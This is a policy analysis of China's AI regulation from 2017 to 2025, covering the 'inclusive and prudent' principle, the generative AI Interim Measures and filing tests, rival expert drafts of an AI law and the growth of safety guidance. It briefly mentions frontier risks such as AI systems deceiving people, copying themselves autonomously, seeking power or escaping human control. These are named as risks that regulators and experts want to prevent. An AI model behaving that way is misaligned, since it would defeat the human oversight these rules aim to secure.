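# China's "Inclusive and Prudent" AI Regulation and the Case for Stricter Safety Oversight Before Release

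## What "inclusive and prudent" means and how it entered AI rules, 2017 to August 2023

China's government calls its approach to AI regulation "inclusive and prudent" (包容审慎). Officials give a new industry room to grow, watch how it develops, and step in when harm appears or a business crosses a safety line. A number of Chinese jurists, scientists and officials think this is not enough for the most powerful AI systems. They want binding safety duties that apply before a developer releases such a system, because some harms could be too large or too fast to correct afterwards. Many of them want a single national AI law to impose those duties. Their opponents answer that early and heavy duties would slow a strategic industry and lock in rules for a technology that regulators do not yet understand. As of early December 2026 China had no such law, but it did have narrower rules, which contain more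 control before release than the phrase "inclusive and prudent" implies.

### A slogan from the platform economy

The idea predates the AI boom by several years. In May 2016 the State Council, China's cabinet, told its agencies to "explore prudent regulation" of internet businesses and the sharing economy. Officials were to monitor new businesses they could not yet judge and let them develop, but tighten control where the potential risk was large. In *数字经济视域下包容审慎监管的法治逻辑*, a study of the principle's legal logic, the legal scholar Liu Quan (刘权, 2022) traces the first explicit use of the full phrase "inclusive and prudent" to January 2017. It appears in the State Council General Office's *国务院办公厅关于创新管理优化服务培育壮大经济发展新动能加快新旧动能接续转换的意见* (2017), an opinion on new sources of growth. Premier Li Keqiang used the phrase before the national legislature that March, promising to base rules for emerging industries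 on the principle.

The January opinion directed agencies to cut approvals before market entry and strengthen supervision during and after it. They were to replace detailed case-by-case rules with preset "safety valves" and red lines that would trigger intervention. They were also not to rush new technologies onto the negative list, a published list of restricted activities that leaves everything else open to everyone.

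Li's favourite example was WeChat, the messaging and payment app. Li told a cabinet meeting in June 2017 that it could not have succeeded under the old style of regulation, according to the government's account, *Premier Li urges inclusive attitude to further promote sharing economy* (2017). Li added that tolerance did not mean leaving the market alone, and that effective supervision mattered more than ever. In a speech that Huanqiu (2017) carried the same month, the premier credited the principle with the rapid growth of e-commerce, mobile payment and shared bicycles.

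The slogan gained legal force on 1 January 2020, when the State Council's *优化营商环境条例* (2019), a regulation on the business environment, took effect. Under Article 55, agencies must leave new technologies and industries enough room to develop while ensuring quality and safety. They may not simply ban a new business or leave it unregulated.

Local governments put this into practice. Jilin province's market regulator offered new kinds of business an observation period of one to two years. Shanxi listed 81 kinds of penalty that its market regulators could waive. Liu describes the underlying attitude as one in which enforcement need not always be strict and officials need not pursue every violation. Regulators should still act at once if a business breaches a safety limit during its observation period.

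Liu supports the principle but acknowledges that it has sometimes failed. China's first peer-to-peer lending platform opened in 2007, and regulators let the sector grow, largely without licences and sometimes without registration. In 2018 a wave of platforms collapsed and investors lost heavily. Ride-hailing rules were loose at first and then became too strict. The government required separate permits for the platform, the driver and the car, some cities added stricter conditions, and a large share of drivers worked illegally. Liu concludes that the right moment to intervene is very hard to find, and that a regulator who waits until a business has a mass of users may find it almost impossible to regulate. These cases were selected, so they don't show how often tolerance works. But the lending collapse is a reason for caution about applying the same method to AI, whose worst failures might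 also arrive all at once.

### Before or after, safety or security

Lawyers call a duty "ex-ante" if a company must meet it before training, releasing or deploying a system. Examples are obtaining a licence, filing with a regulator and passing a safety assessment. "Ex-post" regulation imposes penalties, liability and corrections after a breach or harm. Chinese policy adds a middle stage, supervision while a business operates.

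Each stage of regulation has known drawbacks. Liu argues that licensing slows business, raises barriers to entry and invites bribery. Ex-post regulation fails where no one can undo the harm or compensate for it. "Inclusive and prudent" regulation favours the later stages, but its minimum safety requirement also allows ex-ante duties, so both sides of the AI dispute can cite the principle.

The word *anquan* (安全) is a second source of ambiguity because it means both "safety" and "security". Article 12 of the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Licensing* (2019) uses *anquan* for the state, the public, and life and property, which the English translation renders as "State security", "public safety" and "security of life and property". A Chinese official who asks for more AI *anquan* may be concerned about accidents,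 state secrets, political content or all of these. Stricter *anquan* rules can therefore tighten censorship without requiring tests of whether a model can help build a weapon.

### Who may impose what

China's legislature, the National People's Congress (NPC), and its Standing Committee pass laws. The State Council issues administrative regulations, which rank below laws. Individual ministries and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator that leads on AI, issue rules that rank below those regulations. Guidance documents and technical standards rank lower still. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, writes the standards that matter most for AI safety, and later produced a broader AI Safety Governance Framework. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, tracks the output of all these bodies in its English-language reports on AI safety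 in China.

A rule's rank limits what it can do. Under Articles 14 to 17 of the licensing law, a licence can be created by a law, by an administrative regulation where no law exists, or by a State Council decision. Local legislatures and provincial governments have narrower powers to create licences. A ministry can only fill in the details of a licence that a higher instrument has already created. The CAC therefore cannot, on its own authority, require a licence for training or releasing an AI model.

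A ministry rule also cannot impose heavy fines on its own. The *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalties* (2021) reserves most kinds of penalty for laws and administrative regulations. Where neither covers a breach, a ministry rule may provide for a warning, public criticism or a limited fine. The State Council's *国务院关于进一步贯彻实施《中华人民共和国行政处罚法》的通知* (2021), a notice on applying that law, caps such fines at 100,000 yuan (roughly $14,000), or 200,000 yuan for breaches that damage life, health or financial security. These sums are trivial for a large AI developer, and anything higher needs the State Council's approval.

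Article 12 of the licensing law permits licences for activities that directly affect national security or public safety, but Article 13 allows the state to do without one where supervision after the fact can solve the problem. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about whether such supervision can do so for the most capable models.

### From the April draft to the Interim Measures

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published draft rules for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video, on 11 April 2023. It took comments until 10 May, according to the law firm Zhong Lun's *要点解析丨《生成式人工智能服务管理办法(征求意见稿)》(双语)* (2023). The revised text is the CAC's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), known in English as the Interim Measures. A CAC meeting approved it on 23 May, six other bodies, including the science, industry and public security ministries, agreed to it,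 and it took effect on 15 August.

| Matter | CAC draft, April 2023 | Interim Measures, August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Development and use of generative AI products to serve the public in China (Art. 2) | Services to the public in China; research, development and use without a public service fall outside (Art. 2) |
| Principle | Support for home-grown basic technology (Art. 3) | Equal weight for development and *anquan*; "inclusive and prudent" and graded regulation (Art. 3) |
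| Output | Must be true and accurate (Art. 4) | Providers take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability (Art. 4) |
| Training data | Providers guarantee truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity (Art. 7) | Providers take effective measures to strengthen these qualities (Art. 7) |
| Unlawful output | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat (Art. 15) | Stop and delete it, correct the model, report to the authorities; no fixed deadline (Art. 14) |
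| Safety assessment | All providers, before serving the public (Art. 6) | Services that can shape public opinion or mobilise society (Art. 17) |
| Penalties where no other law applies | Warnings, suspension or termination of service, fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (Art. 20) | Warnings, correction orders, suspension; no fine and no termination (Art. 21) |

The changes to the duties on output and training data did most to make the rules workable. A language model produces likely text and sometimes gets facts wrong, so no provider could have guaranteed accurate output. The CAC changed these duties from achieving a result to making an effort. The lawyer Cai (2023) compared the two texts side by side in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿*, found the final obligations more restrained throughout, and read them as encouragement to the industry.

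In *平衡与发展*, Duan, Cai and Jin (段, 蔡 and 金, 2023), lawyers at the firm Han Kun, welcomed two exemptions from the Interim Measures. Developers no longer carried the compliance burden while still building a model, and companies could use generative AI internally without falling under the rules. Both exemptions made commercial sense in 2023, but they also mean that a developer can train a model of any capability and use it in-house without the Interim Measures applying.

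PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023) treats the removal of fines and termination as a better balance between technological development and control. The measures' legal rank may also have contributed to the removal. The draft's top fine equaled the State Council's ceiling for ministry rules, and such rules cannot create termination of a service as a penalty. They cannot create suspension as a penalty either, though the final measures kept it, and it may be allowed if read as a corrective order. Providers still face penalties under the cybersecurity, data security and personal information laws where those apply.

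Article 3 of the Interim Measures brought the old slogan "inclusive and prudent" into AI rules, alongside "graded and classified regulation" (分类分级监管), which means that the strictness of rules depends on a system's type and level of risk. The Measures contain no grades, and Article 16 leaves the responsible departments to write them.

The CAC relaxed its accuracy requirements, which the technology could not meet, but kept its political ones. Article 4 still forbids content that incites subversion of state power, endangers national security or undermines national unity, and still obliges providers to uphold "socialist core values".

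### The filing procedure and what it tests

Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires both a safety assessment and an algorithm filing under a 2022 CAC rule. The CAC has built on these requirements to create a separate filing (备案) for generative AI services. A provider assesses its own service, or hires an outside assessor, and submits the results to its provincial cyberspace office with its user agreement, data-labelling rules, blocked-keyword list and test questions. The provincial office examines the file and tries out the model, and the CAC in Beijing then reviews the case.

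A provider of a covered service waits for its filing to be accepted before opening the service to the public, although a filing is formally only a notice to the regulator. This makes the procedure hard to tell from a licence, and puts it in tension with Article 39 of the State Council's business regulation, which forbids agencies to create disguised licences, including in the form of filings.

In February 2024, TC260's *生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2024), a technical document on basic requirements for these services, set detailed criteria for the assessment. It lists 31 risks in five groups: content contrary to socialist core values, discrimination, commercial violations, infringement of others' rights, and, for specialised uses such as medical information, inaccuracy or unreliability. The provider must write at least 2,000 questions covering these risks and test the model on at least 1,000 of them,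 and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. Human reviewers also sample at least 4,000 items of training data, of which 96% must pass.

The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should decline, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system, history and culture, so a provider cannot pass by making its model refuse everything sensitive.

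None of this measures what a model could help a determined user do. TC260 advises providers to watch for long-term risks, including systems that could deceive people or copy themselves, and for misuse in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons, but it attaches no test, threshold or consequence to that advice. A model that gave acceptable answers on the listed risks could pass every numerical requirement and still give expert help with a pathogen. The CAC's priorities in 2023 were similar. The official explanation of the Interim Measures, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, lists the problems that generative AI had created as false information, violations of personal information rights, data security, and bias.

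By August 2023, China had controls on public AI services and their content before release, but none targeted a model's dangerous capabilities. The CAC could add tests for these capabilities to the filing process, but only for services the filing already covered. A licence for the models themselves would need a law, an administrative regulation or a State Council decision. Under Article 23 of the Interim Measures, providers must obtain any licence that a law or administrative regulation requires for generative AI services. The State Council had put an AI law on its legislative plan in June 2023.

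## The first draft AI laws and the dispute over licensing, 2023 to mid-2024

The State Council's June 2023 plan listed a draft AI law among the bills for the NPC Standing Committee, but the government published no text. Concordia AI's Spring 2024 report, *The State of AI Safety in China* (Zhou, Ng and Tse, 2024), found that the Standing Committee's next two planning documents did not mention the law directly. In May 2024 the State Council listed it again, still as a bill under preparation. The Standing Committee's 2024 plan referred more loosely to projects on the "healthy development" of AI.

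Observers disagreed about what this meant. The law firm Akin Gump expected the State Council to submit a draft that year (*China's Legislative Plan for AI Law*, 2024). The wording better fits the view of Wang, Zhu and colleagues, whose *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China* interprets it as deliberately vague, giving the government room to wait while the technology changed.

Meanwhile, academics wrote their own drafts. According to the state-run newspaper Global Times, scholars usually supply two or three versions before China passes an important law. The influence of these drafts varies a great deal. DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023), a forum run by a Stanford University project, describes the history of China's personal information law. A government office asked scholars for a draft, which they finished in 2005. The effort then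 stalled for years, and little of their text appears in the law that took effect in 2021. Expert drafts of an AI law are therefore better evidence of what well-placed legal scholars considered workable than of what the legislature would pass.

### The CASS draft: permits for a negative list

The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research institution, produced the first full draft. A team under Zhou Hui, a specialist in internet law, released version 1.0 on 15 August 2023, the day the Interim Measures took effect. Concordia AI organised the English translation, which DigiChina published as *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). Article 3 adopts "inclusive and prudent regulation" as a governing principle, although the draft is the stricter of the two main proposals.

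The draft centers on a negative list of AI products and services that would need a government permit. All others would need only a filing. The regulator would decide what to list based on a system's importance to the economy and society, and the harm that could follow if someone attacked, tampered with, destroyed, stole or misused it. The draft names no entries, and its test of harm does not clearly cover a system that fails or escapes control without an attacker.

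A company would need the permit before it began researching, developing or offering a listed product. This goes much further than the Interim Measures, which do not cover research or in-house use. The applicant would have to be a legal entity established in China, with a Chinese citizen in charge. It would also need specialist safety staff, an ethics review system, an emergency plan and a safety assessment report. The regulator would have 45 days to decide and could extend that by ten days. The company would have to apply again if technical improvements or new uses changed the risk, so a developer that updates its model every few months could face a series of applications.

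Companies not on the list would test their systems before launch and file within ten working days after launch. For an ordinary public chatbot, this would be less demanding than the CAC's existing requirement to file before launch.

The draft adds duties for developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products. These developers would have to publish a social responsibility report every year and set up an independent body, made up mainly of outsiders, to supervise development. They would need a permit only if the regulator put their models on the list.

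A new National AI Office would run the system. In the DigiChina forum, Mingli Shi explained that the aim was to prevent many agencies from claiming authority over the same subject, a problem that a Chinese saying describes as nine dragons governing the water. Shi doubted that a new office would be enough. The personal information law gave the CAC a coordinating role, but several ministries still share the work. In Shi's view, the AI office would need its own powers of investigation and enforcement, and the law would have to limit those of existing agencies.

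The penalty for a serious breach could reach 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 4% of the previous year's revenue, far above the maximum that ministry rules can set. A developer that had neglected its duties and caused injury would have to pay compensation unless it could prove it was not at fault.

Version 1.0 did not exempt small companies or open-source models, which developers publish for others to use and modify. It offered only general relief, through supervised trials with reduced liability, a list of minor violations that regulators would not punish, and leniency for firms with good compliance systems. Qiheng Chen, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, objected that researchers who release open-source models may not be able to afford continuing compliance, and argued that their models put competitive pressure on dominant firms.

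The drafters moved towards this view. They made small revisions in September 2023 and released version 2.0, which kept the negative list, on 16 April 2024. Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024) reported that the new version had more detail on open source. According to Wang and colleagues, it also added tax benefits for spending on AI safety, an ethics committee, and duties for state bodies and platforms. MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024) reported that the drafting group had by then grown to include government advisers and experts from 20 academies and universities, as well as one company.

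### The CUPL draft: duties without a new licence

A competing draft, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), appeared on 16 March 2024. It did not include a negative list. The drafters came from seven institutions, and the lead author, Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law (CUPL), also sat on the United Nations' advisory body on AI. Officials from the legislature's legal affairs commission, the CAC and the foreign and science ministries later attended a meeting on the draft.

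Article 4 says "The State implements inclusive and prudential supervision" and commits the state to both encouraging the industry and assuring safety. The draft creates no licence of its own, since Article 49 requires one only where another law or administrative regulation already does. Instead, every developer and provider would carry out a security risk assessment before offering a product. The assessment would cover bias, effects on the public and on individuals, security risks, ethics review, and whether the safeguards matched the risk. A company could do the assessment itself or hire an outside assessor. It would keep the report for three years but would not have to send it to anyone before launch.

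Heavier duties would apply to "critical" AI, which includes:

- AI used in critical information infrastructure;
- AI with a significant effect on people's lives, freedom or dignity;
- foundation models above a certain level of computing power, size and use.

The draft leaves the thresholds for foundation models blank. Once regulators told a provider that its system was critical, it would have seven working days to register. Developers and providers of critical AI would also have to appoint a responsible person and a security team, assess the system every year, report to the regulator, disclose risks to users and prepare an emergency plan. Regulators could carry out random tests and commission outside audits.

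Article 77 deals with "general AI", defined as AI with broad cognitive capabilities that can be applied in many fields. The Chinese term can also mean artificial general intelligence, so it is unclear whether the chatbots of 2024 would have counted. Developers would have to use value alignment, meaning methods that make a system act according to human values. They would also have to report regular safety assessments to the regulator, but no article makes release depend on the results.

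This draft relies heavily on liability to make companies comply. A provider of ordinary AI would have to pay if it failed in its legal duties and someone suffered damage. For critical AI, the provider would have to pay unless it could prove it was not at fault. A foundation model supplier would share liability if it knew, or should have known, that a customer was using the model illegally and did nothing. Courts could award punitive damages against anyone who knowingly ignored a significant safety risk. The maximum fine would be 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, slightly above the CASS figure.

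However, Article 95 would exempt both scientific research and free and open-source AI from the law. A company that released a highly capable model as open source could therefore avoid every duty in the draft, including those for critical AI, even though it could not recall the model once others had downloaded it.

### One chatbot under three sets of rules

The table shows what each text would require of a Chinese company about to offer the public a powerful new chatbot that is built on the company's own closed model and can influence public opinion.

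| Stage | Interim Measures (in force) | CASS draft, version 1.0 | CUPL draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before development | No permission | Permit if on the negative list | No permission |
| Safety check before launch | Assessment, mainly of content | Security testing and risk management; a safety assessment report if on the list | Security risk assessment, by the company or an outside assessor |
| Permission before launch | Wait for the filing to be accepted | Permit if on the list; otherwise none | None, unless another law requires a licence |
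| Registration after launch | No separate step | If off the list, file within 10 working days | If named critical, register within 7 working days of the notice |

Neither draft would repeal the CAC's rules, so the company might also have to complete the existing filing. Under the CASS draft, the company would need permission before starting work if the chatbot were on a list that nobody had yet written. Otherwise, it could launch first and file afterwards. None of the three texts requires a specific test of whether the model could help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

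### The arguments over licensing

Zhang Linghan had argued for regulatory restraint in a July 2023 commentary on the new Interim Measures. The commentary described the failure to develop AI as "the biggest threat to our national security", in the rendering given by another legal scholar, Angela Huyue Zhang, in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. Yin Hejun, the science minister, made a similar argument in an essay for a magazine that the CAC oversees. He called AI the "largest variable" in the contest between national powers and wrote that "development is the greatest security", but he also supported AI ethics and governance. American controls on exports of advanced chips strengthened this view, because a country already short of computing power has more to lose from delay.

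Licensing also drew practical objections. Wang and colleagues credit the CUPL draft with reducing compliance burdens early on, before a company knows whether its product will matter. In the DigiChina forum, the lawyer Hunter Dorwart warned that overlapping filings and security assessments could make compliance harder to manage. Shi thought a long or vague negative list might hold back technical progress. None of the forum's contributors rejected licensing outright, but several said its merits depended on the list.

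Unknown risks are especially hard to address with a permit required before development, because developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. A regulator would need a substitute measure, such as the amount of computing power used, but the CASS draft does not provide one.

Supporters of earlier controls start from the risk of irreversible harm. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together Chinese and Western experts, met in Beijing in March 2024. The Chinese signatories included Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua University, and Zhang Peng, chief executive of the AI company Zhipu. The signatories agreed on five "red lines" that AI should not cross: copying or improving itself autonomously, seeking power, assisting weapon development, carrying out cyberattacks, and deception. The dialogues also recommended mandatory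 registration for models above a certain capability level. Registration is a form of ex-ante oversight but is weaker than a permit requirement, so these signatures do not amount to support for the CASS list.

Another reason for a law is that the existing rules are weak. Wang and colleagues point out that no administrative regulation dealt specifically with AI. Three sets of CAC rules cover recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI, and technical standards fill in much of the detail. Shanghai and Shenzhen passed local AI regulations in 2022 that called for advance assessment of high-risk applications but did not specify how to classify them. Only a higher-ranking law or regulation could let a safety regulator issue licences or impose large fines.

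Wang Jun, one of the CASS drafters, also argued that public distrust was limiting the industry's growth and that clear obligations would improve the business environment.

Every company on the list would bear the costs of licensing, but the irreversible harms would probably come from a few very capable models, so a short list could in principle address those harms without burdening most of the industry. The CASS team seems to have intended this. However, the list had no entries, so neither side could estimate the costs or benefits.

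Wang and colleagues prefer to legislate in phases, starting with guidance from courts and agencies, testing rules locally, and passing small laws for urgent problems while a comprehensive law takes shape. At least four of the five are also listed among the creators of a later CASS draft, Zhou, Cao and colleagues' *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*. Some people involved in the licensing proposal were therefore also willing to legislate gradually, which suggests that the two camps were closer to each other than their texts were.

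### Angela Zhang's warning about leniency

Angela Zhang argues that China's leniency is a strategy. The state makes AI policy, invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it has little reason to regulate them harshly. Its crackdown on technology companies between 2020 and 2022 erased more than $1 trillion of their market value, and by 2023 the economy was weak and investors were nervous. In Zhang's account, the government used the softened Interim Measures to signal to investors that it wanted growth, and to regulators and courts that they should treat the industry leniently. A Beijing court's decision in November 2023 to grant copyright in an AI-generated image is consistent with this account.

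Zhang expects this to give Chinese companies a short-term advantage and then to create a regulatory lag, with rules falling behind the technology until an accident forces officials to act. The central government can act forcefully in a crisis, but by then the damage may be very hard to reverse. Zhang cites the government's handling of Covid-19, the 2021 energy shortage and the property market. These analogies from other fields show a habit of late intervention, but they don't measure the risk of AI accidents.

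The filing procedure is hard to reconcile with the first half of this argument. Zhang treats it as a licence, and calls China "the first and only country" to require one before such services launch. Eleven companies received approval on 31 August 2023, two weeks after the Measures took effect. Zhou, Ng and Tse count at least 117 registered generative AI products by March 2024, and note that the rules impose compliance costs that companies in most other countries do not face. Zhang argues that approvals came quickly enough not to impede the major firms, and that from late 2023 many companies only had to register their assessments with a local CAC office. Zhang bases this last claim on interviews with lawyers and scholars in Hong Kong, and does not say how many companies benefited.

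The limits of the technology and of the CAC's legal powers are also simpler explanations for some of the softening. A strategy of leniency may have contributed, but the changes do not prove that there was one.

The warning about lag is better supported, because the filing mostly tests content. Zhang notes that some leading Chinese models had not been rigorously tested for dangerous capabilities. Zhou, Ng and Tse found the same gap in safety disclosures from Shanghai AI Lab, Zhipu and DeepSeek. All three developers described efforts to align their models with human intentions or values, but none reported testing for the more extreme risks.

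Zhang also cites Baidu founder Robin Li's statement that Chinese developers had introduced 238 large language models by January 2024, of which only about 40 had approval. The gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because models that are never offered to the public don't need approval.

### How much concern there was

Concordia AI tried to measure Chinese interest in frontier risks, meaning severe harms from the most capable models. Its first report, published in October 2023 just before the international AI Safety Summit in Britain, listed 13 important research groups. For the Spring 2024 edition, Zhou, Ng and Tse collected papers with substantial Chinese authorship on the safety of frontier models, published since April 2023. They found nearly 15 a month over the latest six months, up from six a month over the preceding seven.

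The list of research groups fell to 11, but only because the criteria had become stricter. A group now needed a senior researcher, identified from the last two or three names on a paper, with at least three such papers. The rise in publications is large, though it may partly reflect the growth of research on large models in general. It also measures scientific interest, not support for a licence.

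Concordia's evidence on expert opinion is a collection of statements rather than a survey. It describes a "small but influential group" that worried about existential risk. Gao Wen, a computer scientist who had briefed President Xi Jinping on AI in 2018, warned of human extinction in newspapers under the Communist Party's training school and its publicity department. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, helped convene the safety dialogues. Several prominent figures, including the investor Kai-Fu Lee, wanted companies to devote 10% to 20% of their staff or funding to AI safety. Concordia advises on AI policy in China and discloses that it has taken consulting fees from companies there. A group with its purpose may also be more likely to notice people who share its concerns.

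Public opinion was harder to judge. In the one relevant new poll, from the state-backed news site The Paper in March 2024, 63% of respondents agreed that continued AI development might lead to a loss of control. More than two-thirds of respondents were under 35, and the poll had no question about how they would weigh that danger against the benefits.

Officials voiced the concern mostly in diplomacy. China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety at the British summit in November 2023. Premier Li Qiang discussed red lines and human control at Davos in January 2024, and Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for human control in March. China's security minister, writing in September 2023, was more worried about generative AI as a weapon in the battle for public opinion. At home, the government's 2024 work report launched an "AI+" programme to spread AI through the economy and did not mention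 large models. Zhou, Ng and Tse found that China had issued no new binding rules on frontier AI in the six months before their report.

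## The law is put off while safety guidance grows, July 2024 to December 2025

China's cabinet, the State Council, listed a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024. Its May 2025 plan lists 16 bills for submission to the NPC Standing Committee and 25 more at an earlier stage, but no AI law (State Council, 2025). In a paragraph on science, education and culture, the government promises only to advance "legislative work for the healthy development of AI". The plan was published in abridged form, so the omission isn't quite conclusive, but the commitment is clearly weaker than before.

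The NPC Standing Committee's *2025 NPCSC Legislative Plan* (2025) hardly changed the legislature's wording on AI, again referring to projects on its "healthy development". These projects fall in the lowest of three categories, below 14 bills already under review and 23 due for a first reading, and the committee would consider them only as circumstances allowed. In March the committee had promised the full legislature only further research on AI legislation, as Cao (2025) reported in *Lawmakers to focus on AI, other emerging fields*.

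### A new method or a retreat

Zhang Linghan, lead author of the CUPL draft, denied that the government was backing away from a comprehensive AI law. In essays for People's Daily and Legal Daily, summarised in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* (2025), Zhang argued that legislative plans are not rigid and that AI calls for changes across the legal system more than for a single new statute. Under this approach, the government would add AI to laws already under revision, for example by covering assisted driving in the Road Traffic Safety Law, and pass small, quick rules for specific problems. A comprehensive law would come later. Zhang still held this view in April 2026, describing "an ongoing transition toward a more comprehensive, higher-level AI legal framework" in China Daily.

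The 2025 plans give this reading some support. The road traffic revision is on both lists, the State Council encourages local governments to pass small, fast-moving laws, and both bodies favour trials where conditions are not yet right for a law. But this method suits some risks better than others. A traffic law can set duties for the software that drives a car, while no similar sector law covers testing a general-purpose model before its release.

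The nearest candidate was the Cybersecurity Law, which the legislature revised on 28 October 2025. In the new Article 20, the state promises to support AI research and computing infrastructure, improve ethical rules, and strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and safety oversight. The legislature's spokesman, Wang Xiang, had called it a provision of principle, according to CCTV News' *全国人大常委会法工委:网络安全法拟增加促进AI安全与发展内容* (2025). The article is in a chapter on what the state will do to promote cybersecurity. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* (2025) points out that it gives AI developers no new obligations, before release or after. The same bill revised the law's penalties, so legislators could have attached duties to AI but did not. For supporters of oversight before release, the change of method had so far had much the same effect as a delay.

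Zhou Hui's team at CASS released version 3.0 of its draft law on 29 March 2025, keeping a licensing system for high-risk uses. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* (2025), the main safety addition was protection for whistleblowers. Article 70 would protect people who report major dangers or breaches of the law, including the deliberate distortion of safety assessment results. Companies would need internal reporting channels, the government would set up its own, and anyone who retaliated would face penalties. These protections are useful in any system that relies on companies to assess themselves, because a regulator may otherwise see only what the company chooses to submit.

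The new draft also widened ethics review. Public bodies that research, provide or use AI would have to set up a review mechanism, and smaller companies without a committee could use outside reviewers. Other changes favoured the industry. Developers could train open-source models on copyrighted online material unless its creators opted out, and the government would have to review its own rules and change those that hindered innovation or weakened safety.

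### Whether confidence explains the timing

In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, offer a broader explanation of why Chinese regulation loosens and tightens. They argue that China's leaders favour growth when they think the country is behind in technology and reassert control when they feel strong. The state of the economy also matters, because a government that needs growth is less able to restrain its companies.

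| Period | Economy | View of China's own AI | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Catching up | Heavy investment, few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Growth of 2.3% in 2020 and 8.4% in 2021 | Level with the United States, or ahead, in some fields | Crackdown on technology companies; rules on algorithms and deepfakes |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Growth of 3.1% in 2022 and 5.4% in 2023 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Softer generative AI rules; AI law delayed |
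| From early 2025 | Weak; venture investment in AI startups down by almost half | At the frontier, after DeepSeek-R1 | Unsettled; labels for AI-generated content, closer control of DeepSeek |

This account fits the softening of the generative AI rules in 2023 well, because growth had slumped, ChatGPT had exposed a gap, and American chip controls seemed to threaten the whole industry. It fits other dates less well. Singer and Sheehan write that technological confidence and economic growth moved together until 2025, but their first period combines healthy growth with a belief that China had to catch up. The crackdown also began in 2020, when growth was only 2.3%, a year before the strong rebound.

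The AI law went against the pattern Singer and Sheehan describe. The State Council announced it in June 2023, when youth unemployment reached 21.3%, and dropped it in May 2025, after DeepSeek had restored the leadership's confidence. The weak economy could explain the decision to drop it. But when the economy and the leadership's confidence point in opposite directions, the theory is compatible with almost any outcome, and Singer and Sheehan acknowledge that Beijing's moves have become harder to predict. The absence of an AI law is also an imperfect sign of loose regulation, since such a law might promote the industry. Their account is more useful for explaining why officials softened a particular rule than for predicting when a law will pass.

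### Safety moves up the party's agenda

While the law was put off, the Communist Party's leaders paid more attention to AI safety. In July 2024 the party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for several years, called on the country to "establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system". In February 2025 the Politburo, the party's 24 most senior officials, held a study session on public security. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that the session placed AI alongside disasters, food and drug safety, and cybersecurity as areas where the state should prevent harm. A revised national emergency plan that month also added AI to the risks officials should monitor.

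The Politburo held a session on AI on 25 April, its first since 2018. Much of President Xi Jinping's speech concerned chips, basic research and industrial uses, but he also warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of technology monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response. Concordia AI considers this one of the most specific discussions of AI safety mechanisms in any high-level Chinese document. Officials take their priorities from such decisions and speeches, but these place no requirements on developers before a model's release until a regulator turns them into rules.

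The clearest follow-up was on emergency response. In September 2025 the standards committee TC260 issued guidelines that sort AI incidents into four levels of severity. The highest includes large-scale misinformation that threatens national security. Under the guidelines, companies should prepare response teams, monitor their systems, and notify regulators of significant incidents. The guidelines mention AI-assisted cyberattacks only briefly and do not cover loss of control, and they would mostly help once a system was in use.

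TC260's broader response to the Third Plenum was its AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2024. Commentators from state research bodies highlighted its provisions on keeping AI under human control and aligning it with human values. Version 2.0, released in 2025, pairs specific risks with technical countermeasures and recommends a national system for assessing AI safety. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judges it more detailed and actionable than the first version, with a deeper treatment of the risks of open-source models. This treatment matters for frontier risks because users can remove a model's safeguards once its developer has published it. But the framework is guidance, and companies do not have to satisfy it before a release. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as a technical reference and a possible foundation for later policy.

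China also gained an AI safety organisation, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched in Paris in February 2025. It presents itself as the counterpart of the British and American AI safety institutes. Its members include Tsinghua and Peking universities, Shanghai AI Lab, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. A planning official confirmed in July that the government had supported its creation, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025).

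The Association only partly resembles the foreign institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that it mainly represents China abroad and advises the government. It does not test models itself, although several members do, and it imposes no requirements on developers. They suspect that the party supports the Association more to take part in global discussions than out of deep concern about catastrophe.

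In December 2024, 17 firms, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed voluntary commitments to fund safety teams and test their models, for example by having people try to break the safeguards. Five more had joined by July 2025, when a revised text added a pledge to assess misuse in high-risk settings. The revised text did not define the frontier risks companies were asked to prevent, and the published summaries of signatories' work remained generic.

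### The standards that count before release

The tests that companies face before a public launch became narrower in one important way. On 25 April 2025, the day of the Politburo's AI session, the national standards body released final versions of three standards for generative AI, which took effect that November. The standards are formally only recommended, but providers must submit material based on them when they file a service with the CAC, so in practice they are mandatory.

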